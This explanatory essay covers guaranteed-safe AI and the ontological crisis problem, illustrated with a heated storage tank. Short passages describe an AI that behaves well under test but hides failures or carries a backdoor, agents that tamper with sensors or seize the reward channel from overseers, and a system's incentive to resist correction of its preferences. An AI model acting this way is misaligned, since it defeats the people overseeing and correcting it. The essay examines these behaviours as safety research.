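# World-model revision in guaranteed-safe AI and the ontological crisis problem

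## What does guaranteed-safe AI guarantee, and relative to what?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches that try to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe, or that its risk is below some limit. The proof is always about a model of the world, and the safety rule is written in that model's terms. People correct, refine and sometimes discard their models of the world, which raises the question of what then happens to the rule and the proof.

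The name and the shared framework come from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, co-author Ben Goldhaber said that several of them had separate research agendas and noticed how far these had converged at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the same interview, co-author Nora Ammann used bridges as the example to follow. By Ammann's figure, about a quarter of the bridges of the 1870s collapsed within ten years. An engineer today can put the chance of a collapse within ten years below one in a million, provided that the load stays within a specified limit. The guarantee includes that condition, and a guarantee for an AI system includes conditions of the same kind.

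Tests show how a system behaves only in the cases they cover. Ammann gave two reasons to worry about the other cases. A capable system might behave well under test and badly afterwards, because of a backdoor or because it actively avoids showing its failures. A powerful system will also change the world around it, until conditions no longer resemble those in the tests. Reasoning from a model is one way to cover untested cases, though Ammann did not call it the only way.

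### Three components

Dalrymple and colleagues build the guarantee from three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the world responds to the system's actions. It has to predict what would happen if the system took action A, and what would happen if it took action B instead. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds how well it does so, and must produce a certificate that an outsider can audit.

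Together, the three parts screen what an AI system proposes to do. The system, which may be as opaque as current language models, proposes an action or a policy (a rule for choosing actions). The verifier checks the proposal against the specification inside the world model, and the proposal goes through only if the chance of a violation is below some threshold. People choose both the specification and the threshold, and Ammann sees it as an advantage that both are then open to public debate.

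The framework's world model sits outside the AI system, and ideally people can read it and compare it with the best available science. The AI system may well also have a separate model of the world in its weights.

A model's *ontology* is the set of states, objects and variables it uses to describe the world. A chess program's ontology contains pieces and squares, and a weather model's contains pressures and temperatures at points on a grid. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) used the term more broadly, for the whole model with which an agent predicts and evaluates the results of its actions. The narrower sense is more useful because two models can share an ontology and still make different predictions.

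A specification takes its terms from the ontology. Ammann described it to The Cognitive Revolution as a statement "in the semantic language of the world model", and for Dalrymple and colleagues, the model must therefore be detailed enough to express the specification. In the interview's example of a self-driving car, a Newtonian model with positions, masses and velocities is enough to state a limit on how hard the car may brake. It can't express the rule that the car must stay on its side of a double yellow line, because it doesn't represent lines or colors. Goldhaber added that the car should sometimes cross the line to avoid a person in the road. The model therefore also needs to represent people, or at least distinguish them from other obstacles.

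### The definition in symbols

An appendix to the paper makes the idea exact. It starts from three sets: S, the states that the world can be in; A, the actions open to the system; and O, the observations that the system can receive. A world model m is then a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).

The set O × S contains every pair of an observation and a next state. Δ(O × S) contains every probability distribution over such pairs, and P(Δ(O × S)) contains every set of such distributions. So the model takes the current state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what the system will observe and the world's next state.

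Most textbook models return a single distribution, which requires a probability for everything, including matters on which nobody has good figures. A set of distributions, called a *credal set*, can instead include every distribution that the evidence leaves open. This makes guarantees more conservative, because they have to hold for every distribution in the set, including some that are probably wrong.

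A policy π chooses actions on the strength of what the system has observed. The specification, call it φ, gives each pair of a policy and a model a number from 0 to 1:

φ(π, m) ∈ [0, 1].

The simplest way to read φ(π, m) is as the probability that a system with policy π keeps to the acceptable outcomes if the world behaves as m describes. Where m allows several distributions, a cautious specification takes the lowest of the resulting probabilities. The verifier receives the policy, the model and the specification, and must establish a lower bound, for example φ(π, m) ≥ 0.999999.

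The second argument of φ is the model m, and φ takes no argument for the world itself. The definition also uses the same S for all models, which matters once a revision changes the states themselves.

### A tank that stays below 80 °C

The example here is a controller that heats a storage tank of water. It is a simplified version of a benchmark from reliability research. *Evaluation of a benchmark on dynamic reliability via Fluid Stochastic Petri Nets* describes a system with a tank, two pumps, a valve, a heat source and a controller, which fails if the tank runs dry, overflows or overheats. The example includes only overheating, and its numbers are invented.

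The world model has one variable, the temperature T of the water, so S is the set of possible temperatures. A has two members, heater on and heater off. O is the set of thermometer readings, and the model assumes that the thermometer shows T exactly. Once a minute the controller takes a reading and sets the heater. During a minute with the heater on, T rises at most 2 degrees above its starting value, and with the heater off it does not rise. In either case T may fall, depending on how much hot water the household draws. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely different amounts are, so the model allows every distribution over the possible drops in temperature.

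The specification requires that T never exceed 80 °C. The policy is to run the heater if the reading is 75 °C or lower and to leave it off otherwise.

The verifier can prove this by induction, by showing that the tank starts within the limit and that no single step can take it over the limit. Suppose T is at most 80. If the reading is 75 or lower, the heater runs, and T gets no higher than 77 in the next minute. If the reading is above 75, the heater stays off and T cannot rise, so it stays at or below 80. A tank that starts at or below 80 °C therefore stays there forever, whatever the household does, and φ(π, m) = 1.

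Software can carry out proofs of this kind. In *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata*, Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn (2025) model a tank by its water level. Water flows both in and out when the level is at or above an alarm level, and only in when it is below. The specification is that the level never passes an overflow mark. Their method searches for a counterexample, meaning a level within the overflow mark and a length of time after which the water is above it. If the formulas describing such a counterexample have no solution, the specification holds.

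The method can also leave the flow rates as unknowns and return the weakest condition on them under which the proof succeeds. As long as some water flows in, the condition for their tank is that the outflow is at least as fast as the inflow and the alarm level is no higher than the overflow mark. *Parametric Systems* (2019) does the same for a system closer to the heated tank, a temperature controller with a heating mode, a normal mode and a safe range. For the heated tank, the condition is that the heater adds no more than 5 degrees in a minute, so the assumed 2 degrees leaves a margin of 3.

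### What the proof covers

The result is certain, but it is a result about T. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", but that the methods of the time could not yet give strong assurances about how frontier AI systems behave. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) explain that a guarantee about a controller of physical machinery carries over to the real system if that system fits the model. Because any model deviates from the real world somewhere, they devised a way to check the fit while the system runs.

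Some of the assumptions about the tank are numbers. If a plumber installs a stronger heater that adds 6 degrees in a minute, the water can go from 75 to 81, and the proof no longer applies. These numbers come from measurement and change over time. Reyes Premer, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Model predictive control lowers barriers to adoption of heat-pump water heaters*, ran a predictive controller on a water heater in an occupied house. The best parameter values for their model depended on which measurements they used, and they suggest that in some climates an operator may have to retune the model every winter and summer.

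A less visible assumption in the phrase "the temperature" is that the tank has only one. Water in a real tank forms layers. Cold water enters at the bottom, hot water leaves at the top, and manufacturers design tanks to keep the two apart. Control researchers still often use models with a single temperature, and Reyes Premer and colleagues explain why such models predict the outlet temperature poorly. The error is clearest while someone is drawing hot water, because the cold inflow lowers the model's single temperature although the real water at the top is still hot. Reyes Premer and colleagues instead used two temperatures, one for the upper part of the tank and one for the lower.

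Suppose the upper half of the tank is at 85 °C and the lower half at 65 °C, so the average is 75 °C. If T stands for the average, the specification holds and the proof is sound, but the water on its way to the tap is 5 degrees over the limit. If T stands for a sensor reading, whether the specification holds depends on where the sensor is, and household tanks typically have one near the top and another near the bottom. Nothing in the model determines which of these T is supposed to be. Whoever wrote the specification presumably wanted no dangerously hot water anywhere in the tank, but that condition can't be expressed in the model.

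Other dangers are missing from the model entirely. For example, too much pressure can burst a tank, but the model has no variable for pressure, so the specification cannot limit it and the verifier cannot check it.

Ammann answers this sort of complaint by pointing out that the assumptions are at least explicit, so a critic can object that a particular part of the world model leaves something out. A black-box system also rests on many assumptions, but they are much harder to find. Explicit assumptions are an advantage in the tank example, because anyone who knows water heaters would immediately notice that the model uses a single temperature. They help less when the model omits something that no reviewer has thought of.

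### Where world models come from, and how good they can be

An engineer can write the tank model by hand in an afternoon. Writing models by hand would be impractical for most of the domains that interest Ammann and Goldhaber, and they hope generative AI will draft formal models for people to audit.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tests how faithful such drafts are. The researchers gave five language models the descriptions of nine simple games, three times each, and asked for a formal model with players, states, actions and probabilities. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict mechanical audit, which checks, for instance, that the model runs and that its probabilities add up to one. Only 28 of those exactly matched the researchers' reference model for the game. The main error was adding structure that the reference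 did not contain.

The count of 28 probably understates the drafts' quality, because a draft also loses marks for splitting one state into two or merging two into one, which can be harmless. But a verifier could have worked on any of the 134 drafts, and the audit did not show which of them described the right game. For the study's open-ended situations, it is also unclear what the drafts should be scored against, since several models of the same situation may be reasonable.

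Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models to vary widely in quality and grade them from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 there is no explicit model, and the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a black-box simulator produced by machine learning. At level 2 a learned system generates many candidate causal models, and people test whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the models in full, and a carefully reviewed tank model would be at about this level. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a *sound abstraction* of fundamental physics, meaning that the coarse model allows for every behaviour of the finer model it represents.

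Level 5 uses no world model, so the guaranteed properties must hold in every possible world. Some properties of software meet this requirement. For example, a sorting program can be correct whatever the world is like. The limit on the tank can't be guaranteed this way, because in some possible worlds the heater doesn't respond to its switch.

Specifications also have a scale, from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (a specification that encodes everything people might want in every context). The 80 °C rule covers one quantity in one device, so an ontology with a single variable is enough to state it. A level 7 specification would need an ontology that includes everything people care about, and any later correction to that ontology could affect part of the specification's meaning.

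## What was the ontological crisis problem?

Long before anyone proposed guaranteed-safe AI, researchers were asking what happens to a goal when the model behind it changes. The question arose in Friendly AI research, which looked for ways to build AI systems that would be far more capable than people but still act in people's interest. *So You Want to Save the World*, an overview of the field's open problems, credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2001 writing. One open question it lists is whether Friendly AI is a coherent idea at all, given how confused human values are.

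Much of this research dealt with an idealized agent that has a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible state of the world a number. The agent estimates how likely each of its actions is to lead to each state, and takes the action with the highest expected number. Its designers want the function to stay fixed while the agent learns, so that better knowledge only makes the agent better at reaching the same ends. They also have reason to get the function right from the start. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, pointed out that people correct a present-day system by shutting it down and changing its code, but a system smarter than its programmers would by default have an incentive to protect its existing preferences.

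### A goal without a definition

In a 2016 philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu credits de Blanc with first defining the problem. De Blanc's 2011 paper came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

De Blanc's agent starts with an ontology that its programmers understand. They look at its states and assign each one a utility by hand. An agent that had to keep this ontology forever would not be very powerful, so de Blanc considers one that can upgrade or replace it. Write S₀ for the old set of states and S₁ for the new one. The utility function is

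U : S₀ → ℝ,

and the agent ranks an action a by its expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(s), summed over all states s in S₀.

Ordinary learning changes the probabilities P, and the agent can still use U. After a change of ontology, the agent has probabilities for the states in S₁, but U is not defined for any of them. The sum is then undefined, so the agent cannot compare its actions or plan until it resolves the problem. In an *ontological crisis* like this, the agent's goal is defined in the old ontology but has no clear definition in the new one.

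De Blanc's example is an agent that uses classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics, the movement of atoms determines the temperature. A state in S₀ is in effect a list of atoms with their positions and velocities, so it is easy to score a state by how close the atoms' average kinetic energy is to a target. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. The new ontology may not contain atoms at all, in which case the agent can no longer calculate the average that its goal depends on.

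A physicist could repair this particular goal, because quantum physics has its own definition of temperature, but would have to choose between temperature and the atoms' average energy of motion. The two are no longer interchangeable in quantum physics, because atoms keep some energy of motion even at absolute zero. The old function treats them as one quantity, so it doesn't indicate which one the programmers wanted.

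De Blanc proposed computing a map from the new states back to the old ones. The paper presents this as a first attempt, suitable only for small models of a certain kind.

### Why not define the goal over sensor readings?

An agent may revise its model of physics while the inputs it can receive stay the same. A goal defined entirely over those inputs would therefore always remain defined. De Blanc cites AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, as an example of this design.

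*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes AIXI, an agent that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the environment produces its inputs. AIXI gives shorter programs more weight and discards any that conflict with its observations. Each observation includes a reward, a number between 0 and 1. AIXI calculates the expected total reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed horizon, then takes the first action of the best sequence. Whether the surviving programs describe classical physics, quantum physics or something nobody has thought of, the reward is still a number arriving on the same channel.

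De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. Designers care about what the agent does to its environment, and the reward signal is only a proxy for that, which the agent may try to manipulate. Soares gives the example of an agent whose only input is a video stream and whose reward depends on smiling faces in the picture. A very capable agent would probably put a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera and keep it there. Human overseers could penalize every attempt at tampering, but that would work only until the agent found a way to take control of the reward channel from them.

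Designers also can't count on spotting the shortcuts in advance. Soares cites an experiment by Bird and Layzell, published in 2002, in which a genetic search process was supposed to design an oscillating circuit. The search instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

How serious this is depends on what the agent can do. If the rule for the storage tank were that the thermometer must never show more than 80 °C, a controller that can only switch a heater on and off could not tamper with the thermometer. A more capable agent could run cold water over the sensor and let the tank boil. Sensory goals are not entirely safe from revision either. De Blanc assumes that the set of possible inputs never changes, and leaves the question of replacing an agent's sensors to later work.

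### How bad would a crisis be, and do people have them?

In October 2011, Stuart Armstrong posted an informal typology of how much damage a badly resolved crisis could do, a question De Blanc's paper does not discuss. The post is among those collected on LessWrong's wiki page *Ontological Crisis*. Armstrong thought an agent that no longer understood the world at all would be harmless, but also very unlikely, since the agent's own observations and deductions usually cause the crisis. He saw little danger in a utility function so scrambled that the agent could no longer influence its value. An alien function whose value the agent could still influence would be very dangerous, although people might notice how bizarre the agent's aims had become. He rated a function that resembled the old one with a lot of noise added as worse still, because people would find the change hard to detect.

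The typology added the idea that a smaller change of goal can be more dangerous than a larger one. Its ratings are informal judgments, and readers disputed the cases it rated harmless. One replied that parts of a program, such as one that rewrites and improves code, could keep working coherently after the top-level goal had broken down, and that the result could be unpleasant.

De Blanc had suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, doubted that people know how to do it. The post begins with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model and utility function are both defined in terms of everyday objects. A prankster "upgrades" the model to modern particle physics. The program crashes because the utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colors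 as input, and the new model doesn't provide one.

Wei Dai then argues that human values have the same structure as the robot's. People's everyday models divide the world into the self, other people and inanimate matter, and their values apply to those categories. In such a model, pain is like a label attached to a person, and nothing in a list of particles corresponds to that label. People avoid the robot's problem because they keep the old ontology and use physics only where it improves a prediction, so they don't have to decide which patterns of particles count as pain. Wei Dai doubts that this will still work if minds can one day exist in many copies or merge into groups.

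The wiki page gives the loss of religious faith as a clear human example of an ontological crisis. Wei Dai disagrees, because a world of gods, people and matter is much more like a world of people and matter than like one made of particles.

Several readers did not see this as a crisis. One remarked that learning that apples consist of atoms had not made them harder to eat. Another asked for a concrete case in which people struggle to apply their morality, and the reply was that nobody knows when a fetus becomes able to feel pain, or which animals can. In that example, people are unsure how to apply an old category to a world described in finer detail, but they keep functioning and don't crash as the robot does.

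Wei Dai also raised the possibility that no translation of human values is principled enough to accept, which would make nihilism a reasonable response. A reader thought the problem was instead that too many translations are possible, since requiring the robot to keep gathering change in its original surroundings still leaves a great many, and nothing selects one of them.

### The agent told to make diamond

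In MIRI's later work, the problem no longer depended on a change of model. Soares and Fallenstein start with a world model and a goal stated in some ontology, and ask how to find that ontology inside the model. They call this *ontology identification*, and also ask which kinds of world model allow it. Soares later discussed it more fully in a technical report, which MIRI announced in *New report* on January 22, 2015.

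Both texts use diamond as the example. Real human goals involve things like money or flourishing people, which are hard to define even without involving computers. Diamond can be defined precisely as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Soares scores an agent by the number of such atoms, added up over time.

Suppose that an agent like AIXI has found a program that predicts its camera feed perfectly. The designers know what the program's output means, because it has to match the camera feed, but they don't know what anything inside the program means. The program may contain a detailed simulation of every atom in the room, but no part of it is labeled "carbon", and there is no general rule for getting from an arbitrary program to a count of diamonds. So even if the agent's physics is correct and final, the designers still can't apply a utility function about diamonds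 to it.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page that Pärnpuu attributes to Yudkowsky, distinguishes two gaps in the designers' knowledge. They may not know what diamond is made of at the most basic level, since there may be something more basic than quarks. Or they may know what diamond is but be unable to find it in the agent's representation. De Blanc's case of the classical physicist mostly illustrates the first gap, and the unreadable program illustrates the second. In Soares's view, both can occur together. An accurate quantum model would contain something that corresponds to atoms, but the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases.

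According to Arbital, the second gap is likely to cause trouble first. A realistic agent would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, instead of always simulating every atom. It would also keep looking for representations that need less computation. Switching to a more efficient representation of diamonds could break the link to the goal long before the agent discovered any new physics, or even if it never did.

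The page also calls the step that people find easy *utility rebinding*. On learning about the atomic nucleus, a person who wanted diamonds would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and go on as before. Even this step requires a decision, because an ontology in which atoms have no parts doesn't determine whether carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. The decision hardly matters for diamond, but Arbital compares it with the question of how much weight to give chimpanzees, which have many of the parts and abilities of a human mind and lack others. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of such parts also decides how much weight chimpanzees get, perhaps without noticing.

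Having the agent ask its programmers whenever it is unsure may not solve the problem, because the agent needs a definition of "programmer". If that definition is also in terms of atoms, it too can fail when the agent revises its model of physics.

### Agents that never change their ontology

A reader commenting on Armstrong's typology questioned whether the agents in these discussions could have an ontological crisis. If the designers write an agent's utility function and its *prior*, the probabilities it starts with, in the same ontology, then every hypothesis the agent can consider is also in that ontology. No evidence can take the agent outside it, so the utility function always has a value. When the facts stop fitting, the agent either becomes more and more confused or, if its hypotheses are rich enough, models the new facts using the old objects.

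This could happen with the layered tank, where the water is at 85 °C above and 65 °C below. Suppose the job goes to a learning agent that has a thermometer in each layer. Its hypotheses all contain a single water temperature T and thermometers that may be inaccurate, so it might settle on T = 75, with the upper thermometer reading 10 degrees too high and the lower one 10 degrees too low. The rule that T must not exceed 80 is still meaningful in the agent's model, and the agent calculates that the tank satisfies it, although the water at the top is too hot.

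Arbital describes a more extreme version, an agent called AIXI-atomic. It considers only universes made of classical atoms, and its utility function counts the diamonds in them. If this agent saw the results of quantum experiments in the real world, the simplest explanation available to it would be that an enormous computer somewhere, built of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its camera. The agent would then try to maximize diamond in the imagined universe that contains the computer, and its behavior in the real universe would be unpredictable.

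So the objection is correct about agents with one fixed set of hypotheses and a utility function defined on all of them. The reader who raised it accepted that the function might no longer correspond to reality as its designers intended. That may be worse for the designers than a crisis, because AIXI-atomic keeps running without any sign of an error, whereas the change-collecting robot crashes.

The objection does not apply to other agents. As the same reader noted, De Blanc's agent moves explicitly from one ontology to another. The change-collecting robot gets its new model from somebody else. An agent like AIXI has a fixed set of hypotheses, all computer programs, but nobody knows how to define diamond on that set. De Blanc had also considered giving an agent a single all-inclusive model, with utilities for only some of its states. The agent would then not have to switch ontologies, but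 it would still have to work out utilities for the rest of the states.

A commenter on the Arbital page complained more broadly that the whole problem is an artifact of the diamond example. Diamond is so easy to define, the commenter argued, that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world, which everyone agrees would fail for real human goals. In a serious proposal, the agent would learn from its perceptions what words like "programmer" refer to, and the same mechanism could relearn this under a new physics.

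This is a good reason to expect less trouble from systems that learn their concepts than from systems with hand-written ones. The advantage holds only if the learning picks out the right thing each time, and Arbital's discussion includes an example of how that could fail. An agent could learn what diamond is by looking for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, but only if it can find causes in its model, and an arbitrary prediction program gives it no way to do that. The commenter agreed that getting an agent to pursue things in the real world is a problem, but objected to describing it through diamonds.

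### What became of the problem

Nobody solved the problem in general. Soares called it open in 2015, and Arbital reported that there was not even a candidate formula for utility rebinding. In the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one participant had agreed that the problem was important but called the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because so many hard philosophical questions had to be answered first.

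Colthurst (2013) thought part of the problem was easier than de Blanc had made it, because evidence strong enough to change an agent's ontology would usually also suggest how the old and new ontologies fit together. Special relativity, for example, limited relative velocities and also provided the rule for combining them. Colthurst's larger objection was that de Blanc's translated utility function, though well defined, is probably not the one the agent really wants. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) also criticizes the standard examples because their right answers seem fairly obvious, and it describes a case its author would not know how to resolve.

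Researchers largely dropped one part of the original picture, in which a programmer reads through an ontology and assigns utilities by hand. Arbital lists the problem as another reason why nobody can simply write a utility function into an agent.

Pärnpuu argued that the name covers several different problems. In some cases the model becomes finer or coarser, as when physicists divided the atom. In others the level of detail stays the same but the context changes, as with pointing a finger, which is neutral in one culture and an insult in another. In a third kind of case, the goal turns out to have no object, like the goal of finding a sister who doesn't exist. These problems need different remedies, and some are much easier than others. Pärnpuu's explanation for why the problem had caused so little practical trouble by 2016 was that programmers stayed in control of their systems' representations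 and found it easier to change them by hand than to automate the change.

Researchers continued to study other parts of the problem under new names. In January 2016 Armstrong suggested that an ontological crisis might be the same as a more familiar failure, in which a system trained in one environment goes wrong in another because the regularities it relied on are missing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveyed the wider difficulties of agents that are part of the world they reason about and whose models must fit inside it. Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge, who try to get a trained AI system to report what it knows, adopted the term "ontology identification" for one of the two main difficulties in their work.

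When a system learns its own concepts, the difficulty of the problem depends largely on whether those concepts resemble human ones. In the 2024 discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, one participant expected an AI's ontology to line up noticeably with the human one on purely predictive aspects of the natural world. Temperature and diamond would be among the easier cases on that view, which does not extend to the concepts people use to say what they value.

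## Which changes to a world model leave a safety specification intact?

Temperature may be one of the easier concepts to carry from one model to another, but even a rule about temperature alone can be undermined when the model changes. The rule for the storage tank is that the water never exceeds 80 °C. Some corrections to the tank's model don't change the rule's meaning and only require a new calculation. After other corrections, the rule has several possible meanings, or none, or it keeps its meaning but no longer protects anyone.

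### A corrected constant

The model assumes that the temperature T rises by at most 2 degrees during a minute with the heater on. Suppose the engineers calculated that the heating element supplies enough heat for a rise of 2.1 degrees, then subtracted 0.1 degrees for heat lost through the tank wall. New measurements show that the wall loses only half as much, so the right figure is 2.05. Correcting the figure is a *parameter change*, a revision that alters the model's dynamics or probabilities but keeps its set of states. A state is still a single temperature, and "T never exceeds 80 °C" means what it meant before.

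The proof used the figure of 2, so the verifier has to run again. It succeeds, because the induction works for any rise of up to 5 degrees. It would fail with the plumber's 6-degree heater. The rule is equally clear in both cases, and the owner of the stronger heater learns from the failure that the tank is unsafe by the original standard.

Some parameter changes don't require running the verifier again. If the wall had turned out to lose 0.2 degrees, the rise would be 1.9, and the old proof covers every rise up to 2. The old guarantee also stands if new evidence only removes distributions from the model's credal sets, because the worst case cannot get worse. If the evidence adds distributions, the verifier has to check again.

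### Two layers instead of one

Now suppose the engineers accept that the tank has two layers of equal size, the upper at temperature U and the lower at L. A state becomes a pair (U, L). This is a *refinement*, a revision that splits old states into finer ones, so that each new state belongs to an old one. A state with 92 °C in the upper layer and 60 °C in the lower satisfies the rule if it applies to the mean temperature, 76 °C, but violates it if it applies to the maximum, 92 °C.

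The mean and the maximum are both *translation maps*, functions from new states to old ones. Either map gives the old rule a precise meaning in the new model: the number it returns for the pair must be at most 80. The old model gives no reason to prefer one over the other, because it could only describe tanks with the same temperature t throughout, and both maps return t for the pair (t, t). Taking the lower layer's temperature alone, or any weighted average, also returns t. The maps differ only when the layers have different temperatures, which the old model could not describe.

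| Upper layer | Lower layer | Mean | Maximum | Lower layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 76 | 76, allowed | 76, allowed | 76, allowed |
| 92 | 60 | 76, allowed | 92, forbidden | 60, allowed |
| 90 | 78 | 84, forbidden | 90, forbidden | 78, allowed |

The better reading depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule was meant to prevent scalding, the maximum is clearly better, since the hottest water goes to the tap first. If it was meant to limit the total heat stored in the tank, the mean is better. Either purpose could have produced the rule "T never exceeds 80 °C", and an engineer who has only the old model and the old rule can't tell which one did. Any method for constructing the map automatically faces the same problem.

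### A danger that the model leaves out

Suppose chemists find that an impurity in some water supplies can make a tank of this type rupture at 70 °C. The corrected model needs a variable for the impurity and a state for a ruptured tank. This time there is no dispute about translation, because every new state of an intact tank still has one temperature, and the map drops the rest of the description. The rule keeps its meaning and the proof about T still holds, but the tank can burst at 75 °C with the specification satisfied.

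A *missing cause* like this is harder to notice than the layers, because a verifier that runs on the corrected model with the old rule will report success again. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects "relevant to the safety specification", and they let the specification and the context of use determine how much detail is enough. The one-variable model met that requirement for this rule, because the impurity doesn't affect whether the water passes 80 °C. The rule itself was too narrow for the wider aim it stood in for, which was a tank that doesn't hurt anyone.

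Dalrymple and colleagues do warn about stand-ins. They discuss Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target, and conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if a strong optimizer will work against it. The impurity example is a simpler failure of a stand-in, in which somebody learns a new fact about tanks and the controller doesn't exploit anything.

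The repair is easy once someone sees the need for it. The specification can require T to stay below 70 °C, and the heater can be limited to readings of 67 or lower. Heating from 67 takes the water no higher than 69, and above 67 its temperature doesn't rise, so a tank that starts below 70 stays below 70. But nothing in the old rule or the old proof indicates a limit of 70, so somebody has to compare the new model with the original purpose, which is usually not in the formal specification.

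### A model without a temperature

In the layered tank, each layer has a temperature, but in some physical situations it is unclear whether anything does. Adopting a model of such a situation could be a *replacement*, a revision that leaves no agreed way to map the new states to the old ones.

According to Zhang, Zheng and Di Ventra (2019), in *Local Temperatures Out of Equilibrium*, physicists define temperature as whatever a thermometer measures when it is weakly coupled to a system and in equilibrium with it. This definition gives a single value only if the whole system is in equilibrium. Otherwise, two properly calibrated thermometers will generally show different temperatures in identical states, as *Temperature in relativistic fluids* (2022) points out. One reason, according to *Brownian Thermometry Beyond Equilibrium* (2019), is that energy need not be spread equally over the different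 kinds of motion in the system, so definitions that draw on different kinds can yield different values. The same review treats the existence of temperature far from equilibrium as questionable.

The examples of this condition that Zhang and colleagues review are nanoscale devices, such as a single molecule held between two electrodes. A household water tank never gets into it. Experimenters estimated from the force needed to break the junction that the molecule was roughly 30 degrees above room temperature at about 1 volt. Someone who wanted to keep such a device below 80 °C would first have to choose a definition of temperature, and Zhang and colleagues sort the candidates into five groups. For example, one group uses the point at which no current flows between the device and a probe, and another uses the point at which the probe disturbs the device least.

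The line between refinement and replacement isn't sharp. Gavassino and Antonelli (2025), in *Heat propagation in rotating relativistic bodies*, deal with bodies that are only slightly out of equilibrium. They write that once physicists have fixed one definition of T, any other quantity that equals T in equilibrium is "equally acceptable". This is the same freedom as in the tank, where any map that returns t for two equal layers fits the old model. To a first approximation, their candidates all have the form

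T̃ = T − τ · (the rate at which T is changing),

where τ is the time that the particles need to adjust to new conditions. Different choices of τ give different temperatures, and the difference disappears when T stops changing.

Gavassino and Antonelli pick the candidate definition that leads to a heat equation with well-behaved solutions. An older definition by Carl Eckart, which matches the body's total energy, leads to an equation with no proper solution for rotating bodies, though it still works for some other calculations. These are good reasons for a physicist to choose one definition, but they have nothing to do with harm. Engineers who apply an old safety limit to the new T may therefore be limiting a quantity that physicists chose for its mathematical properties.

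Close to equilibrium, a margin can allow for the disagreement between definitions. By the same induction as before, a tank that starts at or below 77 °C stays at or below 77 °C. It therefore also stays within the 80 °C limit under any other definition of temperature that never differs from T by more than 3 degrees. Far from equilibrium, the definitions may differ by more than that.

### What the formal definition covers

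The appendix to Dalrymple and colleagues' paper first fixes the states S, the actions A and the observations O. It then defines M as the set of all world models, meaning all those with that S, A and O, and defines the specification φ for policies and for models in M.

With the corrected heat loss, the old and new models both have temperatures as states, so both belong to M and φ(π, m) has a value for each. The states of the two-layer model are pairs of temperatures, so that model isn't in M and φ has no value for it, just as the utility function of de Blanc's agent had no value for the states in S₁. The model with the impurity and any model without a temperature are also outside M, although extending φ to the model with the impurity is easy. Of the four revisions, only the parameter change falls within the definition as it stands. A new sensor can cause the same problem through the policy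 instead of the model, because a policy is a function of past observations and actions. Adding a second thermometer changes the set O, so the old policy no longer meets the definition of a policy.

Even for models in M, the definition doesn't guarantee that φ keeps its meaning when a parameter changes. It allows φ to be any function with values from 0 to 1, so φ could measure overheating when the heat loss is 0.1 and something unrelated when the heat loss is 0.05. The rule keeps its meaning because people write it as a formula about states, T ≤ 80, and apply that formula to both models.

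If S had a state for every arrangement of the molecules in the tank from the start, later discoveries would be parameter changes. But someone would have to say which arrangements break the rule, and so choose between the mean and the maximum before anybody has thought about layers. S would also have to include the states of physical theories that nobody has proposed yet. It seems more reasonable to read the definition as describing a single assessment that uses one world model. It works well for that, and Dalrymple and colleagues don't present it as an account of revision.

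### When a proof carries over to a finer model

Researchers in formal methods, the field that proves properties of software and hardware, often work with two models of the same system: a detailed one that is too large to check and a coarse one that a computer can handle. They attach labels to the states in each model so that they can write one specification for both. The specification "never too hot" uses only the label "too hot", so it makes sense in any model that marks which states are too hot.

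This removes the dependence on one fixed S, but the question about the layers becomes how to label the detailed states. Grumberg (2002), in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, notes that a property proved on the coarse model can refer only to coarse values. To interpret that property in the detailed model, one labels each detailed state with the coarse value it maps to. Someone still has to choose the map, which determines whether (92, 60) counts as 76 or as 92.

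Once the labels are in place, the central idea is *simulation*. Katoen (2007), in *Simulation Preorder*, defines it through a relation that pairs detailed states with coarse ones. The coarse model simulates the detailed model if

- every starting state of the detailed model has a partner among the starting states of the coarse model;
- partners carry the same labels; and
- whenever a detailed state can move to some next state, its partner can move to a partner of that next state.

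The coarse model may have further moves that match nothing in the detailed one.

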